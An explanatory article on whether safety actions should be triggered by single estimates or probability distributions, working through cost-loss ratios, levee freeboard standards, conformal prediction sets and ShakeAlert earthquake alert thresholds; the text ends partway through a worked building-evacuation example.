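# Should AI safety actions be triggered by probability distributions or by single best estimates?

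## Single estimates, probability distributions and triggers

Many automated systems turn an uncertain forecast into a definite action. Flood services order evacuations before a river crests, earthquake networks send phone alerts before the shaking arrives, hospital software pages a nurse about a patient who may be developing an infection, and AI agents run commands whose effects nobody can fully predict. Designers must choose whether to trigger the action based on a single best value, such as a predicted magnitude, or on the probabilities of all the possible outcomes. Their choice affects how often the system acts unnecessarily and how often it fails to act when it should.

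A *point estimate* is a single best value for an unknown quantity, such as "magnitude 5.9" or "a crest of 49 feet". A *predictive distribution* assigns a probability to each possible value. It can be used to calculate the *exceedance probability*, the probability that the quantity will be above a given harmful level. A *trigger* is the rule that turns a forecast or score into an action. It can fail through a *missed alert*, when harm occurs without an alert, or a *false alert*, when an alert goes out but the quantity does not reach the harmful level. Lowering a trigger's threshold leads to fewer missed alerts and more false ones, so whoever sets it needs a way to compare how bad the two mistakes are.

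### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have used the same comparison since the early twentieth century. In *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Richardson explains it using a user who can pay a cost C for protection. A user who doesn't pay loses L if the harm occurs.

| | Harm occurs | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| Act | C | C |
| Do not act | L | 0 |

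When the forecast probability of harm is q, acting costs C every time. Not acting costs L on a fraction q of those occasions and nothing on the rest, an average of qL. Acting therefore costs less on average when qL is greater than C, that is, when q is greater than C/L. This break-even probability is called the *cost-loss ratio*. If protection averts only part of the damage, L is the part it averts.

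People who build classifiers usually assign a cost to each kind of mistake instead. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) give the rule in that form: act when the probability exceeds the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative. This is equivalent to the C/L rule, because a false alert wastes C and a missed alert costs L − C more than acting would have, so the threshold is C / (C + (L − C)) = C/L.

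Cost-loss ratios tend to be small in practice. Richardson collects estimates of 0.03 for raisin growers drying their crop outdoors, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A road authority with a ratio of 0.125 should send out the trucks on a 15% chance of ice, even though there will be no ice on 85% of such nights.

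The rule minimises average expense, which is not always what people care about. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) considered a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 and a month of daily forecasts. Average loss was lowest when warnings were issued on 8% of the harmless days, but a user who wanted to limit the total loss in an unusually bad month did best with warnings on 23% of those days. On the forecast-skill curve Stephenson assumed, the higher warning rate catches about three quarters of the events and the lower rate a little under half.

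For public warnings, though, the best threshold can be higher than C/L, because people may stop complying after false alarms. Roulston and Smith (2004) found this when they let compliance depend on the false alarm rate, and raising the threshold was most useful when users were moderately intolerant of false alarms. C/L is therefore a starting point, and a designer needs a reason to set the threshold higher or lower.

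### Two forecasts for one levee

Suppose a levee protects a riverside district against water up to 5 m. Evacuating costs $50,000 and would prevent $1 million of losses in a flood, so the cost-loss ratio is 0.05. Two forecasts both have a mean crest of 4 m and errors that follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The narrow forecast has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the wide one has a standard deviation of 1 m.

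Under the narrow forecast, the top of the levee is 3.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the exceedance probability is about 0.04%. Staying put costs about $430 on average, far less than an evacuation. Under the wide forecast, the top of the levee is one standard deviation above the mean, the exceedance probability is about 16%, and staying put costs about $159,000 on average. The manager should therefore evacuate only under the wide forecast. Both forecasts have the same point estimate, so a trigger that uses only the point estimate has to treat the two days alike and gets one of them wrong.

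A single estimate works as well as a probability for triggering action when every forecast has the same uncertainty. Suppose every forecast for this river had a standard deviation of 1 m. The exceedance probability would then reach 5% when the predicted crest is 1.645 standard deviations below the top of the levee, at 5 − 1.645 × 1, or about 3.36 m. "Evacuate when the exceedance probability is above 5%" and "evacuate when the predicted crest is above 3.36 m" would therefore trigger the same evacuations. The distribution is needed only once, to set the safety margin, and after that the point estimate is enough. Earthquake alert thresholds, which trigger a warning at a chosen level of predicted shaking, can work on the same principle.

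The equivalence fails when the spread varies between forecasts, because no fixed margin is then right for all of them. With a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the matching threshold is 4.51 m. If a river produces both wide and narrow forecasts, a manager who always uses 3.36 m will evacuate needlessly on every narrow forecast between 3.36 and 4.51 m. Using 4.51 m instead would leave people in place under wide forecasts with up to a 31% chance of flooding.

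Weather forecasters have tested whether spread varies that much. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, report that a single forecast becomes more valuable when it is surrounded with a fixed distribution of typical past errors, which amounts to a fixed margin. An *ensemble*, a set of forecasts for the same occasion whose spread represents uncertainty, still does better in the medium range because its spread changes from one occasion to the next.

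Another reason to publish probabilities is that users differ in when they should act. If the standard deviation is still 1 m, a hospital behind the levee with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 should act once the predicted crest passes 2.67 m, while a warehouse with a ratio of 0.2 should wait until 4.16 m. A single yes/no warning cannot suit both. Richardson measured this effect in five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain. Users with ratios near 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts, while users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing over knowing how often it rains. This argument is weaker against point estimates than against yes/no warnings, because if the spread is constant and public, the hospital and the warehouse can each apply their own threshold to the same predicted crest.

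Skewed outcomes can also make summary statistics misleading. Suppose an ice jam upstream has a 98% chance of holding, which would give a 3.9 m crest, and a 2% chance of breaking and sending down 8.9 m. The mean is again 4 m, and the standard deviation is 0.7 m. A manager who assumed a normal curve with those values would calculate an exceedance probability of 7.7% and evacuate. The true figure is 2%, under the 5% line. But an 8.9 m flood would probably do far more damage than one that just tops the levee. If evacuation would prevent $5 million of losses instead of $1 million, the average cost of staying is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000, and evacuating is right after all. When the loss depends on how bad the event is, the exceedance probability isn't enough. The manager needs the whole distribution to multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results.

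The fixed-margin problem affected levee rules across the United States. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used to certify a levee if it stood 3 feet above the estimated height of the 100-year flood, the flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. The extra height, called freeboard, was meant to cover waves, wind and errors in the estimate. Certification could free the community behind the levee from compulsory flood insurance. The National Research Council's *Levee Certification* (2000) shows how much protection the 3 feet gave at 13 sites. A levee that met the rule had a 45.3% chance of holding the 100-year flood at East Peoria, Illinois, and a 99.9% chance at West Sacramento, California; Portage, Wisconsin; and Hamburg, Iowa.

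In 1997 the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many of these levees, agreed on a mixed rule with FEMA. If a 3-foot margin (freeboard) gave a levee less than a 90% chance of holding the 100-year flood, the levee had to go up to the height that gave 90%. If it gave more than 95%, the levee could come down to the height that gave 95%. The required margin ran from 1.6 feet at Hamburg to 5.8 feet at Sny Island, Illinois. Builders still work to a margin, but the margin differs by river. The National Academies describe a later Corps regulation, from 2006, that requires a risk analysis in every flood damage reduction study and forbids using freeboard to allow for uncertainty.

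### When the mean is enough

In a well-known class of problems, a decision maker can ignore the spread of a probability distribution and still choose the best action. Economists call this property certainty equivalence. Herbert Simon described it in 1956, and Henri Theil extended it in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957). Theil considered a planner who must act now and again in later periods. Under certain conditions, the planner can replace every uncertain quantity with its mean and still choose the first action that maximises expected utility.

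The result holds when the system responds linearly to the planner's actions and costs are quadratic, meaning that they grow with the square of the error. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online lecture with worked code, checks this numerically by raising the noise in a small control problem from zero to a standard deviation of 3. The best response to any given state stays the same, while the expected cost rises in proportion to the square of the standard deviation.

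*Certainty equivalence* (2024), a set of lecture notes, shows why. If the loss is the squared distance between an action a and an outcome with mean m, the average loss equals (a − m)² plus the variance of the outcome. The variance doesn't depend on a, so the best a is m. Steering towards the centre of a lane is roughly like this, at least for small errors, because drifting left is about as bad as drifting right and a little drift does very little harm.

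Evacuating a town, by contrast, is all or nothing, and the loss jumps when the water reaches 5 m. The same notes give an example of what can go wrong with only two actions. The choices are −1 and +1, and the loss is the distance from the chosen number to the outcome, which is −1 with probability 99% and 99 with probability 1%. The mean outcome is 0, midway between the choices, so a person working from the mean has no reason to prefer either. Yet the average loss is 1 for choosing −1 and 2.96 for choosing +1. The notes prove that when the loss is a plain distance, acting on the mean never leads to more than three times the lowest possible average loss. No such limit exists when the loss has a jump in it. Under the wide levee forecast, staying costs $159,000 and leaving costs $50,000, so staying already costs more than three times as much, and the ratio would rise without limit as the district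 became more valuable.

Even with squared error, the spread matters again once the system can *defer*, handing a case to a person or another system instead of deciding it. Schneider and colleagues derive the best policy for a predictor whose loss is the squared error when it answers and a fixed amount when it defers. It should answer with the mean if the predicted variance is no more than that fixed amount, and defer otherwise. Many safety decisions involve a similar choice between deciding a case and handing it on.

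A further condition, which may be the most demanding, is that the planner has no doubts about the model. In *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, Hansen and Sargent (2004) point out that Simon's and Theil's planner is unsure only about which random shocks will arrive. They then study a planner who suspects the model is slightly wrong and wants a policy that holds up under the worst model near it. This planner can still forecast and optimise in separate steps, but the size of the shocks, which did not affect the policy before, now does.

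### Calibration, chance and model error

The levee calculation used the stated probabilities without correction. The cost-loss rule works only if those probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that events given a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time. Richardson notes that forecasters can usually fix a poorly calibrated system by relabelling its output. For example, if events given 20% have been happening 30% of the time, forecasters can report 30% instead.

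A calibrated forecast can still be worthless. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives the example of a predictor that ignores all the evidence and always returns the long-run frequency. Suppose a river tops its levee on 2% of winter days and the forecaster announces 2% every morning. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, but a manager with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05 will never evacuate, even when the river is about to flood, because the forecast doesn't distinguish dangerous days from safe ones. Simeone proves that, among all policies that use only a calibrated forecast, treating its probabilities as true gives the best average result, though that result may still be poor if the forecast is uninformative.

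The scores that researchers use to compare models can hide this. Schneider and colleagues asked which common scores rank models in the same order as the quality of the decisions they support, averaged over some range of cost ratios. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, doesn't do this for any range. Plain accuracy does only if missed and false alerts are equally bad. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, does if every cost ratio from 0 to 1 counts equally, a strange assumption when the known ratios are clustered near zero. In Richardson's rain data, five-day forecasts of more than 20 mm in a day had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, where 1 is perfect, yet the users best placed to benefit got around 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

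Any stated probability involves two sorts of uncertainty, which machine learning researchers call aleatoric and epistemic. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) give the usual distinction in *probly*, a paper on a software package for measuring them. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the outcome itself, which would remain even if the forecaster had the true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not having the right model, and more data can reduce it. A system can represent part of its epistemic uncertainty, for example by training several models and measuring how far they disagree. When Hofman and colleagues compared methods on photographs, a single network was hard to beat at picking out which familiar images to leave unanswered, but an ensemble of networks was clearly better at flagging images of a sort absent from the training data.

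The reported spread does not cover *model error*, a fault in the model itself. If a faulty gauge made every prediction 0.8 m too low, the earlier narrow forecast of 4 m, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, should have centred on 4.8 m. The real exceedance probability would be about 25%, but the manager would see 0.04%. The crude rule does better here, since a manager who evacuates at any predicted crest above 3.36 m would have got everyone out. A wide fixed margin costs money on ordinary days, but it also gives some protection against a model whose predictive distribution is too narrow. The case for acting on a narrow distribution is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the narrowness is justified.

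Before 1997, the levee agencies certified any levee whose expected chance of flooding was below 1% a year. FEMA then found that designs meeting this standard had as little as 0.1 feet of freeboard and only a 50% to 75% chance of containing the 100-year flood. The agencies dropped the standard after three years. The National Research Council attributed most of the trouble to an immature method and the Corps's inexperience with it, not to the idea of using probabilities. The calculation had left out some sources of uncertainty and ways a levee can fail other than by overtopping.

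Scarce data causes a similar but less obvious problem. Simeone shows that if a decision maker estimates an action's payoff by averaging past cases, the true payoff falls short of the estimate about half the time. He describes a remedy in which the decision maker considers every distribution reasonably close to the observed frequencies and chooses the action that does best under the worst of them. How close the distributions must be depends on the number of cases. For a yes/no event, his formula with 100 past cases guarantees, at 95% confidence, only that the observed frequency is within about 15 percentage points of the truth. Getting within one point takes about 22,000 cases. The formula is cautious, but it gives some idea of how hard it is to justify a 5% trigger for a rare disaster from past cases alone.

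### Acting on a prediction set

According to Simeone, whether a decision maker needs the whole distribution or can use something simpler and easier to guarantee depends on its goal. An agent that maximises average utility needs the full distribution of the unknown state given the evidence, because the average weights every possible outcome by its probability, as the ice jam example showed. An agent that mainly wants to guard against bad outcomes needs less. For example, if it ranks actions by the result it can count on with 95% probability, it can use a *prediction set*, a set of possible answers built to contain the true one with a chosen frequency. It then takes the action whose worst case within the set is least bad.

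In the levee example, the set could be all crests up to the level the river has a 95% chance of staying below. Under the wide forecast, the set reaches about 5.6 m, so the worst case is a flood and the manager evacuates, while under the narrow forecast it stops at 4.5 m and the manager stays. The cost-loss rule gave the same decisions, but only because the 5% probability left outside the set happens to match the cost-loss ratio. With a 99% set, the manager would evacuate once the chance of flooding reached 1%, whatever the evacuation cost.

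Simeone proves that the cautious agent loses nothing by using a set, provided the set is designed for the decision. Any set with the right coverage gives a valid guarantee, but a badly shaped one gives a weaker guarantee than necessary. For a forecast of 4 m with a standard deviation of 0.55 m, the usual central 95% interval, which leaves out 2.5% at each end, reaches 5.08 m and triggers evacuation. A set that leaves out the full 5% at the top reaches only 4.90 m and does not trigger it. The central interval extends higher because half of the 5% it leaves out covers very low water levels, which would not require evacuation anyway.

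Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, raise the more serious objection that the worst case inside the set ignores outcomes outside it, and for a safety decision the catastrophe may be one of those outcomes. In the ice jam example, where there is a 2% chance of 8.9 m, a 95% set can contain only the 3.9 m crest and look perfectly safe. They propose scoring each action by its worst loss inside the set plus a penalty. If the worst loss outside is larger, the penalty is the difference between the two multiplied by the share of probability the set leaves out. For the $5 million flood, staying put then scores 0 plus 5% of $5 million, or $250,000, against $50,000 for evacuating. This overstates the true average loss from staying put, $100,000, because the method assumes that the whole 5% falls on the worst outcome. The method still favors evacuation, and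 it requires only a bound on the worst loss, not a probability for it.

Prediction sets are appealing largely because of conformal prediction, a method that builds them from past errors on top of any existing predictor, including one that gives only point estimates. For the river, a forecaster could collect 99 past forecasts that weren't used to build the model and subtract each predicted crest from the observed one. The forecaster would then sort the 99 errors from lowest to highest and take the 95th, which might be 0.9 m. If today's predicted crest is 4 m, the prediction set is everything up to 4.9 m. If today's case is of the same kind as the past ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This holds even if the errors don't follow a normal curve or the model is bad, but a bad model produces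 large errors and therefore a wide set.

In this basic form, the method adds the same 0.9 m to every forecast, so it is a safety margin with a guarantee and has the limits of any fixed margin. To get sets that widen on uncertain days, one can divide each past error by the spread the model predicted for that day, take the 95th of those ratios, and multiply it by today's predicted spread. The counting argument still holds, but how well the sets adapt depends on how well the model predicts its own spread.

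The guarantee assumes that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their probabilities. *Distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model was built on and those it is now applied to, breaks that assumption. A new dam upstream or a storm larger than any in the record would cause such a shift.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. Coverage of 95% overall can mean 99% on the nine days in ten when the river is low and 59% on the tenth, when it is high and someone must decide whether to evacuate. Wang and Dobriban note that a guarantee for each set of conditions is generally impossible when the inputs are continuous measurements, such as rainfall or river level. Their method aims to improve decisions in each case but guarantees coverage only on average.

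## ShakeAlert: choosing the shaking level that sets off an earthquake alert

ShakeAlert is the public earthquake warning system for California, Oregon and Washington. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs it with universities and private companies, and phones in California have received its alerts since 2019. Strong shaking can arrive within seconds, so nobody has time to review an alert before it goes out. The system sends alerts when single estimates of magnitude and shaking reach thresholds that people set in advance. The USGS allows for uncertainty mainly by setting the shaking threshold low.

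### From the sensors to the phone

An earthquake sends out fast P-waves and slower S-waves, which do most of the damage. Sensors near the source can detect the P-waves, and a computer can then warn places the S-waves have not yet reached. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*, by McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, describes how the software that went live in March 2024 does this.

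About 1,400 seismic stations stream data to four processing centres, and roughly 950 satellite-positioning stations measure how far the ground has moved. Three algorithms estimate the source of the earthquake. EPIC, the fastest, needs P-waves at four stations and uses only the first few seconds of data from each. It estimates the location and magnitude, usually in time for a first alert four to six seconds after the earthquake begins. FinDer uses peak accelerations to estimate a line that represents the ruptured fault, which matters in large earthquakes because the shaking spreads from the whole fault. GFAST-PGD uses the satellite data to estimate the magnitude of the largest earthquakes, and ShakeAlert uses that estimate only once it reaches 7.0. Another program combines the results into one source estimate.

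Magnitude describes the size of an earthquake at its source, so each earthquake has only one. The shaking that hurts people varies from place to place, so ShakeAlert has to predict it separately. It puts the magnitude and distance into ground-motion equations, which are fitted to records of past earthquakes, and gets the median shaking expected at each distance. It expresses this on the Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) scale, on which 3 is weak shaking, 4 is light and 6 is strong. ShakeAlert then draws contours around the source, each enclosing the area where the predicted median is above a given level. Because intensities are rounded to whole numbers, the MMI 4 contour runs where the median is 3.5.

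Companies and agencies licensed by the USGS deliver the alerts. Each chooses a minimum magnitude and a contour, within limits set by the USGS and the states. *Earthquake Warning California* lists magnitude 4.5 and MMI 3 for MyShake, the state's free phone app, and magnitude 5.0 and MMI 4 for Wireless Emergency Alerts, the text messages that phones receive automatically. Google's Android system sends a silent notification inside the MMI 3 contour and a loud "Take Action" alert inside the MMI 5 contour.

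Each of these thresholds implies a probability, even though nobody has to name one to set it. When McGuire and colleagues compared predicted with recorded shaking, the errors had a standard deviation of between 0.75 and 1 MMI unit. If the errors are normally distributed, we can calculate the chance of strong shaking (MMI 5.5 or more) at the edge of each alert area.

| Alert | Minimum magnitude | Contour | Median at the edge | Chance of strong shaking at the edge |
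|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyShake | 4.5 | MMI 3 | 2.5 | 0.1% or less |
| Wireless Emergency Alert | 5.0 | MMI 4 | 3.5 | 0.4% to 2% |
| Android "Take Action" | 4.5 | MMI 5 | 4.5 | 9% to 16% |

The chances are higher closer to the source. They are rough, because the comparison used the highest prediction for each place, however late it came, and the first predictions are less accurate. Still, under the cost-loss rule, they imply that a Wireless Emergency Alert is worthwhile for people at the edge if the disruption of taking cover is less than about a hundredth as bad as the harm it would prevent.

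Uncertainty also changes during an earthquake. The first magnitude estimates rest on very little data and tend to be too high. Version 3 handles this with a fixed rule, the Alert Pause, which keeps every contour within 100 km of the source for five seconds after the first alert. In May 2023, the first estimate for an earthquake near Prattville, California, was magnitude 6.4, and five seconds later it had dropped to 5.5. The pause kept wireless alerts from going to Sacramento. A predictive distribution that narrowed as data came in could have had much the same effect, but the pause requires only a time limit and a distance limit.

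### What an alert at the median misses

Shaking has a 50% chance of exceeding its median, so a user who acts when the predicted median reaches the damaging level is acting on a 50% chance that shaking will exceed that level. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) asked how well this rule would work in a system that made no mistakes about the earthquake itself.

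The imaginary system is given the final magnitude and extent of every rupture the moment it begins, and it always predicts the median shaking correctly. It cannot predict how far the shaking at a particular place will differ from the median. That difference depends on the energy of the rupture, the rock the waves pass through and the local ground. In current equations, this scatter has a standard deviation of about a factor of two. If the median is 10%*g*, a peak acceleration of one tenth of gravity, the real value will lie between 5%*g* and 20%*g* about two thirds of the time.

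Records of strong shaking are too scarce to measure such a system's performance directly, so Minson and colleagues simulated it. They took 480,000 years of artificial Californian earthquakes, about 40 million ruptures, from a forecast model of the state's faults and made a catalogue of the shaking in each of four cities: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Bakersfield. They made a fifth catalogue from 10 million randomly placed earthquakes. For each earthquake they calculated the median shaking, added random scatter to simulate the actual shaking, and checked whether the median would have led to the right decision. All five catalogues gave similar proportions of correct, false and missed alerts.

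The results below come from the random catalogue and apply to a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20%*g*, roughly the level seismologists call very strong.

| Alert when the chance of exceeding 20%*g* is at least | Equivalent predicted median | Damaging earthquakes missed | Alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48.6%*g* | 98% | 6% |
| 50% | 20%*g* | 72% | 31% |
| 10% | 8.2%*g* | 27% | 70% |

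Even a system with perfect knowledge of the earthquake would miss nearly three quarters of the damaging cases if it alerted only when the median predicted shaking reached the damaging level, because small earthquakes are so common. Earthquakes one magnitude unit smaller are about ten times as frequent, but at the same distance they shake the ground about half as hard. So for every earthquake with a median of 20%*g*, there are about ten with a median of 10%*g*. The one at 20%*g* has a 50% chance of exceeding the damaging level. Each of the ten has only a 16% chance, but together they produce an average of 1.6 damaging cases, about three times the 0.5 expected from the larger earthquake. The system would miss all the damaging cases from the smaller earthquakes because their median is below the alert level.

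Minson and colleagues assume the same scatter for every earthquake, so a fixed safety margin works as well here as it did for the levee with a constant spread. Alerting at the median is a problem because it leaves no margin.

The right margin depends on costs. Minson and colleagues consider a user whose preventable damage costs 100 times as much as the protective action. If this user acts when the median forecast reaches the damaging level of shaking, alerts reduce the total cost of earthquakes by 28%. Acting at a 5% probability of damaging shaking, when the median is only 6.4%*g*, reduces it by 80%, even though 79% of the alerts are false. The cost-loss rule would set the trigger even lower, at a 1% probability, or a median of about 4%*g*.

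Minson and colleagues also argue that a missed alert must always cost more than a false one, since otherwise the warning would be useless. They expect that even users with expensive protective actions will do best with a threshold well below the damaging level. That does not hold for every user. Suppose acting costs $80 and prevents $100 of damage. A false alert wastes $80, but a missed alert costs only $20 more than acting would have, so this user should wait for a probability of 80%. Such a user has little to gain from alerts, though, because even a perfect system would cut the losses by only 20%. Getting under a desk takes only a few seconds, but an emergency shutdown of a nuclear power plant costs more than $250 million, and Minson and colleagues themselves doubt that early warning suits such plants.

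### Setting the alert threshold below the target

In *Optimizing earthquake early warning alert distance strategies*, Saunders, Aagaard and colleagues (2020) tested alert areas for the magnitude 6.4 and 7.1 earthquakes near Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019. They used 91,000 responses to a USGS survey about what people felt. ShakeAlert aimed to reach everyone who experienced shaking of MMI 4 or more. An alert area based on the median predicted shaking would have reached fewer than 20% of them, even with the correct magnitude and location. Adding two standard deviations of uncertainty to the predicted shaking raised the share to more than 94%.

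Alerting a wider area also means alerting more people who feel less than the target level of shaking. To alert 95% of the 5 million people who felt MMI 4 or more in the smaller earthquake, the system would also have had to alert 14 million people who felt less than that, about three quarters of everyone alerted.

The USGS uses two thresholds for ShakeAlert, which it explains in its *Phase 1 Technical Implementation Plan* (2025) for extending the system to Alaska. The *target threshold* is the level of shaking that people need to be warned about. The *alert threshold* is the predicted level at which the alert goes out, and it is set lower to leave a safety margin. In *How low should we alert?*, Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom (2022) used shaking maps from 143 earthquakes to work out how far apart the two should be for targets between MMI 4 and 6. They looked for alert thresholds that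 would reach as many people at the target level as possible while keeping most of the extra alerts to places where people would probably feel something. In a USGS seminar, Saunders described lowering the alert threshold as equivalent to building the uncertainty of the ground-motion model into the alert area.

A low alert threshold also gives people more warning. They need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on, and the size of a large earthquake is not clear for several seconds. According to McGuire and colleagues, the MMI 4 contour extends 100 km from the source once the estimated magnitude reaches 5.6, often in the first alert of a large earthquake. The MMI 5 contour extends that far only at about magnitude 6.7, typically 5 to 10 seconds later. In tests on onshore earthquakes of magnitude 6 to 7, allowing five seconds for data and delivery delays, only about a quarter of the places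 with strong shaking would have had more than ten seconds' warning from alerts based on the MMI 5 contour. A threshold below the target would therefore be useful even if the ground-motion equations had no scatter.

The best margin depends on how the system predicts shaking. The PLUM method predicts the shaking at a place from what nearby sensors have already recorded, without estimating the earthquake's magnitude. *Alert Optimization of the PLUM Earthquake Early Warning Algorithm* (2022) reports that PLUM performs best with an alert threshold close to the target, except that the strongest shaking needs a somewhat lower threshold for alerts to arrive in time.

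The right alert threshold also depends on the place. Minson, Cochran and colleagues (2022), in *What to expect when you are expecting earthquake early warning*, propose choosing a level of performance first, such as a warning for at least 95% of the times that a given shaking level occurs. They find that the alert criteria would then have to vary by location, partly because shaking is more variable at some sites and partly because some sites get more of their hazard from unusually strong outliers. One threshold for the whole West Coast will protect some towns better than others, just as 3 feet of freeboard gave very different protection on different rivers.

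In their Version 3 findings, McGuire and colleagues conclude that alert providers could raise their minimum *magnitude* to about 5.5 without harming performance in large earthquakes. This is compatible with keeping the shaking threshold low. In a large earthquake, the first magnitude estimate is usually above 5.5, so the higher minimum would rarely delay an alert, and the great majority of alerts with estimates below 5.5 are for earthquakes that do no damage. Raising the shaking threshold, however, would reduce warning time by seconds in damaging earthquakes.

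In the earlier simulations, most damaging shaking came from small earthquakes that shook harder than expected, so setting a minimum magnitude of 5.5 means deliberately not sending alerts for some of these. The loss is probably smaller than that suggests. Minson and colleagues' figures give a predicted median under 4%*g* at 20 km from a magnitude 5.5 earthquake, so the chance of reaching 20%*g* there is about 1% at most. Small earthquakes do most of their damage closer than that, and within about 30 km of the epicentre an alert often comes too late to help. But McGuire and colleagues tested the change for large earthquakes, and a provider who also wants to warn people about moderate ones can't assume it has no downside.

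### Alerting people who turn out to be safe

Officials have sometimes lowered alert thresholds under public pressure before anyone had worked out the consequences. In 2019 the Los Angeles alert app used a threshold of MMI 4, and many residents complained when they felt the Ridgecrest earthquakes but received no alert. Officials announced the next day that they had lowered the threshold to MMI 3, as Popular Science reported. *How low should we go when warning for earthquakes?* (2019) urged more caution because researchers were only beginning to understand how people respond to alerts and often had to rely on anecdotes.

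A magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County, north of San Francisco, showed the effect of an MMI 3 threshold on 24 June 2026. *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (Russell, 2026) reports that at least 657,000 people got an alert from MyShake and that the USGS expected the total across all services to be well over a million. Phones went off as far away as Oakland, Berkeley and Concord, though most people in the Bay Area felt nothing. Robert de Groot of the USGS said the system had "performed exactly as designed". Alerting at weak shaking gives people near the epicentre more time to react, but it inevitably also alerts people too far away to feel anything.

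A minimum magnitude of 5.5 would probably not have spared the Bay Area the alert, because this earthquake was just above it. A higher shaking threshold would have, but it would also have slowed the alerts near Ukiah, where the earthquake caused damage and injuries. McGuire and colleagues suggest that the system could send alerts quickly and readily near the epicentre and be stricter further out, where it has time to wait for a better estimate. The Alert Pause is already a step towards this. In a magnitude 7.0 earthquake, the MMI 4 contour extends about 300 km and the MMI 5 contour about 120 km, and they think an alert distance between the two would serve most purposes.

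Whether a million mostly needless alerts are too many depends on how much harm each one does. If people only look at their phones or crouch under a table, the harm is tiny, and de Groot regards such alerts as good practice for a major earthquake. But people can also hurt themselves while responding. *The urgency-necessity earthquake alert trade-off* estimates this harm for Israel by combining data on people injured indirectly during missile attacks with the uncertainties of Truaa, Israel's earthquake warning system. It compares urgent alerts, which sometimes go out for harmless earthquakes, with later and more certain ones, which leave people less time to protect themselves. Urgent alerts had much lower estimated injury costs than delayed ones.

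Missile attacks are an imperfect stand-in for earthquakes. People run for shelter during an attack, and they may be more or less frightened by an earthquake alert, so the injury rate could differ in either direction. The study is nevertheless valuable because it uses injury data where most calculations use an assumption, and the result still favours acting early. The researchers recommend that Israel consider lowering its magnitude threshold. According to The Media Line's *Earthquake Alerts To Begin at 4.5 Magnitude, Israel’s Home Front Command Says*, the country alerts affected areas from magnitude 4.5 and the whole nation from magnitude 6. An Israeli officer defended alerting selectively, saying that every siren makes civilians "stop their life routine".

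Needless alerts may also do harm over time if people stop responding to them, the reason Roulston and Smith gave for raising a threshold above the cost-loss ratio. In October 2024, Israel's Truaa system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and sent the country's first public earthquake alert to more than a million people. For *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026) surveyed 1,043 people shortly afterwards and compared those who had received the alert with those who had not. The public remained largely willing to follow alerts and had considerable tolerance for false ones, although less than for false missile alerts. *Public preferences and expectations from an earthquake early warning alert*, by the same researchers, reports that the public's preference for urgent alerts had not changed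 significantly since surveys in 2022 and 2023. These results are encouraging, but they concern a single false alert in a country that had lived with almost daily missile alerts for a year, so they don't show how Californians would react to several needless alerts a year.

### Triggers that use the probability directly

ShakeAlert's planners once intended to calculate more than a median. *Decision criteria for Earthquake Early Warning applications* (Wu, Beck and Heaton, 2012) described a planned version in which three algorithms would each produce a probability distribution for the earthquake's magnitude, location and time, and a central program would merge them. The paper also proposed a method for acting on such a distribution, called ePAD (earthquake probability-based automated decision-making). For each possible action, including doing nothing, ePAD averages the consequences over all possible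 levels of shaking, weighting each by its probability, and then takes the action with the best average.

When there is only one possible action and one damaging level of shaking, with a fixed cost for each kind of mistake, this comes down to the cost-loss rule. Wu and colleagues show how the corresponding threshold for the median moves with the spread. If scatter follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, the user should act once the median reaches

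damaging level × e^(−zσ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the shaking and z is the number of standard deviations that leaves the trigger probability in the upper tail. For a 10% trigger, z is 1.28. With a damaging level of 20%*g* and scatter of a factor of two, the formula gives 8.2%*g*, the figure in the earlier table. If the scatter were a factor of 1.5, the user should wait for 11.9%*g*, and if it were a factor of three, the user should act at 4.9%*g*. With a 50% trigger, z is zero and the spread makes no difference, so a user whose cost-loss ratio happens to be one half needs only the median.

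Wu and colleagues also worked through a case in which, as with the ice jam, the harm depends on how severe the event is: an evacuation alarm in a four-storey concrete building in Los Angeles. (They chose the alarm only to test the method, since the standard advice is to take cover and stay inside.) They assumed a loss of 20 lives in a collapse and 2 in a partial collapse, and that the alarm would save 40% and 80% of those lives respectively. They set the cost of the disruption at the equivalent of 0.2 lives. The alarm is therefore worth sounding when

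8 × P(collapse) + 1.6 × P(partial collapse) > 0.2.

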